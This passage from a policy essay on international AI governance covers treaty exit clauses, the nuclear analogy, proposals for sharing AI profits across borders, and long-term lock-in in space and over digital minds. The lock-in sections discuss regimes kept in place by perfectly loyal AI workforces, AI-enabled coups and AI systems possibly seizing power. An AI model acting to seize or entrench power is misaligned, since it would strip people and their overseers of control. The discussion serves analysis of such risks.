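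Negotiators also have to decide how restrictions end, which most proposals neglect. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. Most set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke argues that a condition for relaxing an AI treaty should track the real level of risk, be easy to verify, respect sovereignty and have worked before, but no single condition meets all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies might spend the last year preparing to race. A council of safety experts could judge the risk better, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it.

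Finke proposes combining them. The restrictions would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation founded at the start would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing them. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that length because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A longer notice period might leave members bound by the restrictions while an outsider built the means to overtake them. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, though, and would give the remaining members little time to respond. Finke estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about seven months, so a country could lose or gain a large part of that lead during the notice period.

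Review dates are less controversial than triggers and would probably be adopted first. But AI would change drastically between reviews held every five years, so the treaty should also let the technical committee call a review early.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Politicians often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI rules similar to those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the world's chemical weapons inspectors, make the broader point that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

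Sceptics reply that AI spreads too easily. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that this made an IAEA for AI unlikely. The UN's advisory body had similar doubts. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and states control much of what is needed to produce it. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, which may not be true of weapons that use AI.

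Critics are right that finished models can't be controlled like uranium, because anyone with a copy can run them. Their argument is less convincing for training, because the supply of chips is easier to monitor than the nuclear trade ever was. An inspection agency could therefore adapt the IAEA's methods to data centres.

The political differences are harder to overcome. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study in the review by Hatz concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warns that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the weapons from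 spreading.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. An AI version would let the United States and China continue developing advanced AI while limiting everyone else, and the two governments might well agree to it. It could keep dangerous systems away from criminals and reckless smaller states, but it would do nothing about a race to superintelligence or a loss of control in the United States and China.

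Fear has also helped nuclear diplomacy more than AI diplomacy. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive inspections because they believed nuclear war would be intolerable, and cites John F. Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Many AI researchers and executives have signed statements that rank the danger of AI with that of nuclear war, but no government has yet accepted inspections on that basis.

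Hatz finds the analogy useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts, helps people avoid repeating plans that have failed, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. That seems fair, though the analogy is more useful for anticipating how a treaty might fail than for deciding what one should contain.

### Does it take a disaster?

Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. The IAEA emerged after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres. Chesterman accepts that governments can sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe, as with the Montreal Protocol. But he thinks climate change is the more worrying example, because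 governments still find it hard to act even though scientists largely agree about it.

The pattern is real, but this list includes only the crises that produced institutions. The Baruch Plan failed while the memory of Hiroshima was fresh, and the IAEA was not founded for another eleven years. According to historical work in Hatz's review, governments seriously considered ideas between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive, but the opportunity then passed. A crisis can therefore make an institution possible without producing one. Some useful institutions were founded without a disaster. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, now influences banking rules around the world without a treaty.

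The ozone agreements suggest how early general commitments and later binding ones might fit together. States signed a framework convention of general commitments two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. About two years after that publication, governments agreed to costly, binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. They could move quickly because the convention was already in place.

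In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Cass-Beggs and colleagues worry that governments in the middle of an AI crisis would adopt ill-considered measures. An AI disaster might also leave people unable to respond, in which case no institution would be created afterwards. These are good reasons for acting early, but they don't refute Chesterman's claim, which is about what governments usually do.

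The events of 2026 give that claim some support. In May, Glenn's slides quoted Bengio as saying that the UN's Scientific Panel had no group on AGI, and that some members resisted discussing loss of control because they thought it hypothetical. The Panel's brief on loss of control, the Security Council briefing and the US–China warning channel followed in September, after the OpenAI incident. These steps demanded little of governments, and none of them limited what a developer may build. Supporters of a treaty would be wise to draft the protocols for inspection and emergency limits now, since governments may be frightened enough to sign them only for a short time.

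## Proposals for sharing the gains across borders

A welfare state can only share income that its government can tax. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. An AI developer can serve millions of customers over the internet without one. If a hospital in a poor country pays an American company to read its scans, the United States can tax the profit, but the hospital's government usually can't. That government can tax the sale, though the hospital would probably end up paying much of the tax.

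If profits from AI are concentrated in a few countries, welfare systems elsewhere could face more claims without any share of the new income. Foreign aid crosses borders, but donors can cut it in any budget. The main proposals for improving on aid differ in whose consent they need and in what would happen if the winner of the AI race decided to stop sharing.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | What backs the promise | If one firm or state dominates |
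|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Companies that might earn enormous profits | Contract law | Raises the most money, but the company can more easily defy it |
| Coordinated taxation | The developers' home countries and their customers' countries | Treaties, tax authorities and control of markets | The dominant state can refuse |
| Global fund for AI | Donors | Reputation | Can still help a little, if suppliers will sell to it |
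| Wide shareholding | Companies and their home governments | Property law and investors' influence | The home government can seize or restrict the company |
| Shared access | Developers, chip makers and governments that control exports | Little, unless the technology is already abroad | The supplier can cut off most kinds of access |

### A promise to give away extreme profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits that are enormous by the standards of the whole world economy. Like an income tax, the clause has brackets, which depend on a company's profits as a share of world output. The authors offer these rates as an illustration:

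| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to $24 billion plus $464 billion, or $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. Divided equally among ten billion people, this would be about $50 each a year, which would matter a great deal to the poorest but would not replace anyone's wages.

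World output is roughly $120 trillion today, so a company would owe nothing until its profits pass about $120 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far less than that. But the clause counts all of a company's pre-tax profits, not only those from AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, passed the threshold in 2025, mostly because of advertising. A company with profits of $150 billion would owe $300 million, or 0.2%.

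The promise was meant to look cheap to companies. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a developer with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting later payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their legal argument also depends on this low expected cost. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what the board could expect at the time.

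Both arguments weaken as the windfall gets closer. If the chance were 10% and the same payments began in five years, the method would give an expected cost of about $288 billion. A board could have signed in 2020 as a gesture of goodwill, but persuading one would be much harder now that some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research next year.

Fear of a worse outcome, such as nationalisation, might still persuade a company's board to share its profits. During the Second World War, a mining company in the Belgian Congo made so much money from uranium that it began to worry about being nationalised. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined, because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

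If a company did sign, the organisation due to distribute the money would be a party to the contract and could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ways to block the obvious methods of avoiding payment. For instance, the clause could cover subsidiaries, and if the company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. A harder problem is a company that keeps its reported profits low by spending its income on more and more chips while its power grows. The company and the distributor might also agree to rewrite the contract. The 2020 report cites OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a precedent, but OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

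The sum also depends on how many companies share the windfall. If two independent companies each made profits of $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and they would owe only $45 billion between them. One company with profits of $5 trillion would owe $488 billion. So the clause raises the most when a single company dominates, which is also when a court would find it hardest to make the company pay.

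In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that having governments tax the windfall might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs the consent of only a few companies and can send money abroad. They would consider excusing a company from part of its payment if the clause and taxes together became too heavy. That seems fair to the company, but it would let the home government raise its own taxes and take the money first, so people in other countries would lose their share.

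### Taxing the profits together

In October 2021, after years of talks at the OECD, more than 130 countries backed a tax deal with two parts, or pillars. Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals make from customers there, even if the companies have no local office. It would cover companies with sales above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. The customers' countries could tax a quarter of the profit above that margin, divided among them in proportion to sales.

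For a company with sales of $200 billion and profits of $80 billion, the first $20 billion of profit falls within the 10% margin, and a quarter of the remaining $60 billion is $15 billion. A country with 1% of the company's sales could tax $150 million of that $15 billion, and at a rate of 25% it would collect $37.5 million.

If sales were $10 trillion and profits were $5 trillion, the same rule would give customers' countries $1 trillion to tax. A 25% tax would raise $250 billion, about half as much as the windfall clause. Most of it would go to rich countries, because they buy the most, and a country whose people could not afford AI would receive almost nothing.

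Pillar One has stalled. It depends on a treaty that at least 30 countries must ratify, including the home countries of most of the affected companies. That second condition cannot be met without the United States, where President Trump declared in January 2025 that the whole deal had no force.

Pillar Two has done better, and dozens of countries have applied it since 2024. It sets a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with sales of at least €750 million. But it mainly discourages companies from moving profits to tax havens and does little to move revenue to the countries where customers live. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules, though a country can still apply the minimum to profits that an American company reports within its borders. Congress had earlier considered a retaliatory tax on investors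 from countries that enforced those rules. The exemption is a bad sign for taxing AI because it shows that a powerful state can get a tax agreement changed after other countries have written it into law.

For AI, the IMF's planning exercise favoured taxing economic rents, which are profits beyond what investors need to make a project worthwhile. If investors would build a data centre for a return of $8 billion a year and it earns $30 billion, the extra $22 billion is rent. A government could take half of that rent and the data centre would still be a good investment. A tax on every robot or AI system would discourage useful automation that is barely profitable. Barhoumi and colleagues also suggest using AI to catch tax evasion, and want benefits that don't depend on having had a job.

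This is sound advice for a country that has rents to tax, but a country that imports its AI has few, and a tax on individuals' capital income raises money where the shareholders live. Barhoumi and colleagues call for cooperation between countries but do not propose a formula for dividing the revenue. Without one, better taxes on AI could raise revenue in rich countries without narrowing the gap between countries.

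Developing countries have taken the matter to the UN, where governments are negotiating a framework convention on tax. One of its first protocols would cover services that companies sell across borders, including AI. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and its opposition to global rules on AI gives little reason to expect it to return.

Countries could act without American consent by taxing sales of AI or threatening to shut a supplier out. A large market such as the European Union might get a reasonable settlement this way. The threat is weaker from a small country, or from any country whose banks and hospitals could no longer run without the supplier.

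### A global fund for AI

The UN's advisory body proposed a global fund in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". In the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres says every country needs at least computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with hardly any AI capacity to those that build leading models. In the bottom two tiers, returns are often too low to attract enough private investors. Guterres thinks these countries should start with a small amount of local computing power and rent the rest over the internet, paying with their own revenue, aid or philanthropy.

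The fund would have to pay for planning as well as equipment, because chips are of little use to a government that has not decided what to do with them. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he said in July he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network. He named no donor in either announcement, and the fund, which is still a proposal, seems to have received no pledges since.

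The target is also small. If the UN divided it among the 118 countries that had joined none of the main AI initiatives by 2024, each would get about $25 million. By the World Bank's estimate for 2026, five American companies will spend as much as the whole target on AI infrastructure every day and a half. The money could pay for training, data in local languages and some shared computers, but could not make up for lost wages or tax revenue.

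Even a well-known fund can struggle to reach its target. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, sought $18 billion for 2026 to 2028. It recorded pledges of $11.9 billion from 47 donors, about two-thirds of its target, while several long-standing donors had yet to commit. It had more than twenty years of work against widely understood diseases behind it. A new fund for AI would have to ask the same finance ministries for money without such a record.

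Donors would have to consent to each contribution, and nobody could force them to keep a pledge. But the fund could start without the United States or any particular company, and before anyone earned extreme profits. If one country came to dominate AI, the fund would still depend on that country's willingness to sell it chips and models.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

People in other countries could share the gains by owning part of the AI companies, rather than through taxes on the companies' owners. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares open to buyers around the world. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell.

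Bostrom's main argument is that courts and investors already understand property rights, while a new world body for AGI might take decades to build. Bostrom also calls the model "basically the status quo", since anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in some of the companies that build AI or supply the chips. Rival states that owned part of the leading company might also feel less need to race against it, though Bostrom expects only a marginal effect.

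The proposal looks better when the alternative is a project owned by the American state. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8% of humanity. The comparison is fair, but both figures describe extreme inequality. Most poor people own no shares, so they would gain nothing from a hundredfold rise in the share price.

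Governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on their behalf, as Bostrom suggests. But shares bought at the market price are not a gift. A government that puts $1 billion into AI shares has $1 billion less for schools, and the price already reflects what other investors expect AI to earn. The better reason to buy them is insurance. A country that depends on call centres would own shares that gained value if AI caused those call centres to close. If its $1 billion of shares rose tenfold and paid out 4% a year, it would receive $400 million annually, but the countries that most need this insurance are also the least able to pay for it.

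Shares also do not have to carry equal voting power. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held 1-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes, even though the profits would be widely spread.

The developer and its home government would both have to consent, and the government would have to keep its word for a long time. Bostrom would put the commitments into laws and treaties and place some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the home government broke its promise. Well-connected shareholders at home would also have a reason to resist nationalisation. These protections might be enough for an ordinary multinational, but Bostrom admits that AGI companies could be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers, because they would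 have vast profits and few employees, and voters might blame them for lost jobs.

The host government could also leave share ownership unchanged but restrict the company's foreign sales on security grounds. Foreign shareholders would then collect dividends from a technology they were not allowed to use. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better. Competition among several companies would turn some of the profit into lower prices, which would help customers everywhere without a treaty, provided they could pay and the exporting government let them buy. If there were only one company, its shareholders would gain more and everyone else would depend on them.

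### Sharing the technology instead of money

A country may want access to AI more than money. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of specialised chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Shared models would also help, since a hospital that adapts an existing model to its own language avoids the enormous cost of training one.

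The security problems depend on what the supplier shares. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do | Can the supplier take it back? | Main security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Ask questions and build services | Yes, at once | Criminals may use it too, though the supplier can watch for abuse |
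| Time on computers abroad | Run and adapt its own choice of models | Yes | The supplier may not know what the recipient is running |
| Chips in a local or regional centre | The same, under local control | Only with difficulty | Someone may resell the chips or use them for weapons research |
| Model weights | Run, copy and change the model | No | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards |

The safest forms of access for the supplier are the least dependable for the recipient. A health ministry that uses a model over the internet can lose access overnight in a trade dispute. If the ministry has the weights, the supplier can't switch the model off, but it also can't recall the model if it turns out to help people make weapons. At the General Assembly in September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for computing power and language models in every region, along with the ability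 to audit the systems people use, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That would reduce dependence but create many more sites to secure.

One compromise is to share weights only for specialised or older models. A program that reads scans or spots crop disease can do much good and little harm, and a general model that has been public for a year adds little to what criminals already have. Stronger models could stay on the supplier's computers, under a contract that states when the supplier may withdraw access. Recipients could also accept inspections in return for chips, much as the IAEA combines access to nuclear technology with safeguards.

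Developers would have to agree to any of these proposals, and so would the governments that license chip exports, chiefly the US government. A contract gives the recipient some protection, but an exporting government can override it in an emergency. In 2021 India halted most exports of Covid vaccine when its own cases surged, although the international sharing scheme COVAX was counting on Indian supplies. If a dominant state came to see computing power as vital to its security, it would probably do the same. Chips and model weights already delivered would keep working but gradually become outdated.

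### Promising before anyone knows who will win

Countries can agree to share gains most easily before they know which of them will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of hosting the company that earns an extra $1 trillion. If each promises to give the other 20% of those earnings should it win, each is equally likely to pay or receive $200 billion. The promise costs neither country anything on average, and it ensures that the loser still gets a share. Once one country has won, keeping the promise costs it $200 billion.

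The United States and China could make such a bargain. Most countries have no realistic chance of winning, so they cannot offer a share of future profits. They would have to offer something else, such as minerals, sites for data centres, access to their markets or their signature on a safety treaty. The poorest countries have the least to trade, and for them the argument for sharing rests mostly on fairness and the winners' interest in a stable world.

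A transfer made now is more dependable than a promise to pay in 2060, because nobody would have to persuade the winning company to start paying. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version of the windfall clause in which a non-profit body holds bonds that turn into shares once profits pass a threshold. A company could go further and hand over ordinary shares immediately. If a developer worth $1 trillion gave 1% of its shares to an international trust, the trust would have $10 billion, more than three times the target for the UN's fund. If the company's value then rose tenfold, the stake would be worth $100 billion. The trust would need legal protection, because the company could still dilute its stake by issuing new shares and the company's home government could still freeze it.

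## Decisions that would bind later generations

If a trust held AI shares for the world's poor, its rules and any mistakes in them could outlive everyone who wrote them. Later generations have usually been able to amend such rules, ignore them or overthrow whoever enforced them. Some researchers think advanced AI could make it much easier to bring about lock-in, a state in which an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard for later generations to change.

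*What is lock-in* quotes a definition that covers anything very likely to stay true for a very long time. A stricter one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single AI authority at the top of the world order, with values that never change. The looser definition is more useful here because a treaty can bind people for a century without a world ruler. Researchers have argued in detail for taking lock-in seriously, but states have debated only some of the decisions that might lead to it, mainly those about space.

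### How a regime could outlast its founders

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders and social changes that favour new values have all made past regimes unstable. A ruler also needs officials and police, who can desert, and eventually a successor, who may have different goals. Obedient machines in those officials' and police officers' jobs would remove the risk of desertion, as they would in an AI-enabled coup.

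AI might also solve a ruler's problem of succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a regime that stores a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy the text exactly, but each generation of judges and priests has read it differently. A stored model would also preserve how the text is interpreted.

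Suppose a regime has a chance *p* of changing course each time power passes to someone new. Its chance of surviving *n* successions unchanged is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10% and a new leader takes over every twenty years, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting 200 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 1,000. If machines made successions unnecessary and cut the risk of change to 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 90%.

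That 0.01% figure is invented, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone could achieve it. A model must keep learning to cope well as the world changes, but that learning may gradually change its values. Nobody has shown how to build a model that keeps learning while its goals stay fixed.

A country could also secure resources before its rivals can. With steady growth, a country that is a year ahead stays ahead by the same proportion, but with accelerating growth the gap widens. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy whose size is *e*^(*t*²) at time *t*. A country one period ahead starts with an economy 2.7 times the size of its rival's, and the ratio grows to about 20 after one period and about 150 after two. This assumes that the rival cannot copy or buy the leader's technology, although rivals have usually managed to do so.

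The boldest version of the argument is that societies could stay the same for billions of years. Holden Karnofsky, who argued this in a series of essays, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that the main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". A society would need a yearly risk of change below about one in 1.4 billion to have even odds of lasting a billion years. But an oppressive regime that nobody could remove for two centuries would be bad enough, and that requires much weaker assumptions.

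### Claims on resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. But it set up no court, inspectors or automatic sanctions, and it does not clearly settle who owns material taken from lunar soil, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026).

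*Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su, 2022) argues that the ban on appropriation does not extend to exploiting such resources. According to *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, states and experts still disagree sharply about whether space mining is legal. Several countries have nonetheless authorised it in their own laws, starting with the United States in 2015. The American-led Artemis Accords, which 70 countries had signed by July 2026, include principles on using space resources but are not legally binding.

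This dispute would matter far more if AI and robots made industry in space cheap. On the figures MacAskill and Moorhouse use, solar farms capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would supply more than a billion times the energy the world uses today. Whoever built them first could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, whose territory grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still underpins its power after several revolutions. Other star systems might be even harder to take back, because the distances seem to favour whoever is already there.

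Nobody is close to doing any of this, but states are now negotiating the first detailed rules. A UN working group is drafting principles on space resources and aims for consensus by 2027, according to *Outer Space*, a UN transcript of an April 2026 meeting. The group published a new draft in September, before the first of six planned meetings. The principles would not be binding, but Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks they may become the foundations of international law on the subject. Much of the 1967 treaty, for example, came from a non-binding UN declaration of 1963.

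The principles may leave out a great deal, judging by the drafts. In July 2025 the group's chair and vice-chair circulated a version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, with disputed wording in brackets. One bracketed phrase would exclude satellite orbits and solar energy, the largest resource of all. States "may" review the principles as mining develops, but the draft sets no date for this. One member proposed that states consider an international body to ensure compliance, a proposal the group had not yet discussed in detail. By October the group was also considering a clause, discussed in Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. Later drafts have replaced these texts, and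 the wording could still change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose adding a rule that missions beyond the Solar System need broad international consent. They think states might not object, perhaps because the subject gets little attention in space law.

### The legal status of digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems, or simulations of people, that might have experiences and interests of their own. Scientists do not agree on what makes even an animal conscious, so developers may create huge numbers of digital minds without knowing it. Their behaviour will be poor evidence either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build companions that act as if they have feelings, but also to train systems to deny having feelings, because owning a product that had rights would be awkward.

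No treaty deals with the welfare of digital minds. Human rights treaties base their protections on the dignity of the human person. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation under which governments should not give AI systems legal personality. The sensible aim is to keep people and companies answerable for what their machines do, but the provision leaves open what anyone would owe a machine that could suffer.

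Rights designed for people would often work badly for digital beings. If every copy of a digital person had a vote, one whose copies doubled every week would have more than a million votes after twenty weeks. Rights to own property and make contracts might give AI systems a peaceful alternative to seizing power, but could also speed up the gradual disempowerment of humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want research before legislation. They also suggest minimum design standards, such as that sentient systems should be able to express their interests truthfully, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave their situation.

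It would be hard to correct the mistake of giving digital minds the vote, or of denying them any protection. Once they had the vote, a parliament could take it back only with their consent or through a coup. It could add protections later, but by then whole industries might depend on digital minds' unpaid work, and nobody could undo the suffering. Standards that protect their welfare without giving them political power look like the safer first step.

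### The rules under which powerful AI operates

Developers now decide how their models should behave when instructions conflict, including how sure a model must be that a president's order is unconstitutional before refusing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to answer such questions early, because later systems may inherit the answers. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have still not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, and no international body reviews whom a government's AI would obey.

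AI might also enforce agreements. Two states could restrict their automated armies so that neither could break a treaty, or let an AI system they both trust police it. Either approach would help prevent the cheating that threatens any AI treaty. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a deal could stay in force even after both sides regretted it.

International rules can last a very long time even without advanced AI. The Security Council's five permanent members have had their veto since 1945, and any amendment to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five. Under the Charter, governments were to consider a general review after ten years, but no review conference has ever met. States can still ignore the Council or act outside it, and often have, but they could not do so under a global authority with its own automated forces.

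### What the UN has built for the long term

World leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, together with the Global Digital Compact. In *Future Generations in Global Governance*, Tilbury (2026) describes the declaration as the first agreement between governments to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. It is not legally binding, and Eco-Business reported in *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* that legal experts wanted stronger wording based on rights.

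| Body or step | What it can do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Help states apply the Declaration and raise it in negotiations | On hold, with no UN money |
| Focal points in UN agencies | Encourage long-term thinking in everyday work | First meeting planned for early 2026 |
| UN Futures Lab Network | Teach UN staff foresight methods | Existed before the Declaration |
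| Group of Friends | Press other governments to act | Convened by Jamaica and the Netherlands |
| High-level meeting of the General Assembly | Review what states have done | Due in 2028 |

The UN had drawn up the envoy's terms of reference and budget by July 2025, but its member states' budget committee had already declined to pay for the post. The UN's progress tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, attributes the delay to the organisation's finances and continuing reforms. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* proposes philanthropic funding instead. That might save the post, but the envoy would depend on donors, some of whom might have views about AI. Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will probably decide.

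The Blavatnik School of Government also proposed a UN Forum on Future Generations, where countries could share experience, but the UN has not created one. Nothing in the table can delay or veto a decision. If the transition is as fast as some people expect, the 2028 meeting could come after some of the decisions it should inform.

Tilbury contrasts the UN with the European Commission, which adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, under a named commissioner. The Commission has moved faster than the UN, though much of its strategy concerns jobs, housing and health care for people already alive.

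The United Nations University notes that some countries, including Wales, Hungary and Finland, have experimented with official guardians for future generations. Hungary's guardian began as an independent commissioner but became a deputy to another official in 2012. Such posts last only as long as present governments want them, which limits how well they can protect future generations.

### Settling principles early or waiting

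People who want early decisions point out that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has gone almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so the next set of rules may last as long. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and countries find it easier to agree before they know who will benefit. People who prefer to wait argue that digital minds and space industry will be much better understood later, perhaps with the help of AI.

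Suppose a government has a 60% chance of choosing well now and a 90% chance if it waits, but waiting carries a chance *x* that a rival settles the matter badly first. Waiting is better if 0.9 × (1 − *x*) is more than 0.6, that is, if *x* is below one-third. So a government can reasonably wait on voting rights for digital minds, which no rival can settle for everyone. It has less reason to wait on claims in space, where one country could act first.

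The same people often support both approaches. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends "keeping our options open" and also working out now what rights AI systems should have. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems, such as nanotechnology, mostly for later.

Critics can object that this work distracts from people whom AI is already harming. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson made a related complaint when they said the UN's Scientific Panel neglected company liability. A small foreign ministry with one AI official does have to choose, and that official should usually put discrimination or fraud before asteroids. But the objection is weak as a criticism of UN spending, because member states would not fund even one envoy.

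The more serious worry is that today's powers could use future generations as a pretext. A government might call its lead a safeguard for humanity, or support a ban on claims in space because it already controls the most valuable resources on Earth. Developing countries have good reason to suspect any freeze that leaves them behind. They would have less to fear from a freeze that guaranteed them a share of later gains and a vote on when it ended.

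### Can a temporary rule stay temporary?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions in space that are temporary or take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. States tried something similar in the Moon Agreement of 1979, whose members promised to create an international system for mining once it was about to become feasible. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined. Putting off the details did not help, because the main powers also disagreed about the principle.

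Temporary rules that the main powers accept can last much longer than planned. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims without accepting or rejecting them. Since 1991, any state with a vote under the treaty has been able to demand a conference to review it, but none has. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990. The suspension is still in force because lifting it requires three-quarters of the votes.

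An AI-enforced rule could be locked in more firmly than today's international whaling rules. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. A treaty enforced by machines that nobody could switch off would not let a country leave in this way, even if the treaty's only purpose was to keep options open.

An expiry date does not make a rule neutral either. If all 193 UN members vote on a ban, a two-thirds majority is 129, so 65 states can keep the ban forever if repeal requires two-thirds, or end it if renewal does. The better default depends on which mistake people could still correct. Governments can repeal a ban on interstellar probes in any year, but they cannot recall a self-copying probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. That ban should therefore continue by default, and a simple majority should be able to lift it. Rules on digital minds need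 more frequent votes, because waiting could itself do harm. In either case, the states that enforce the rule should not be able to veto ending it.
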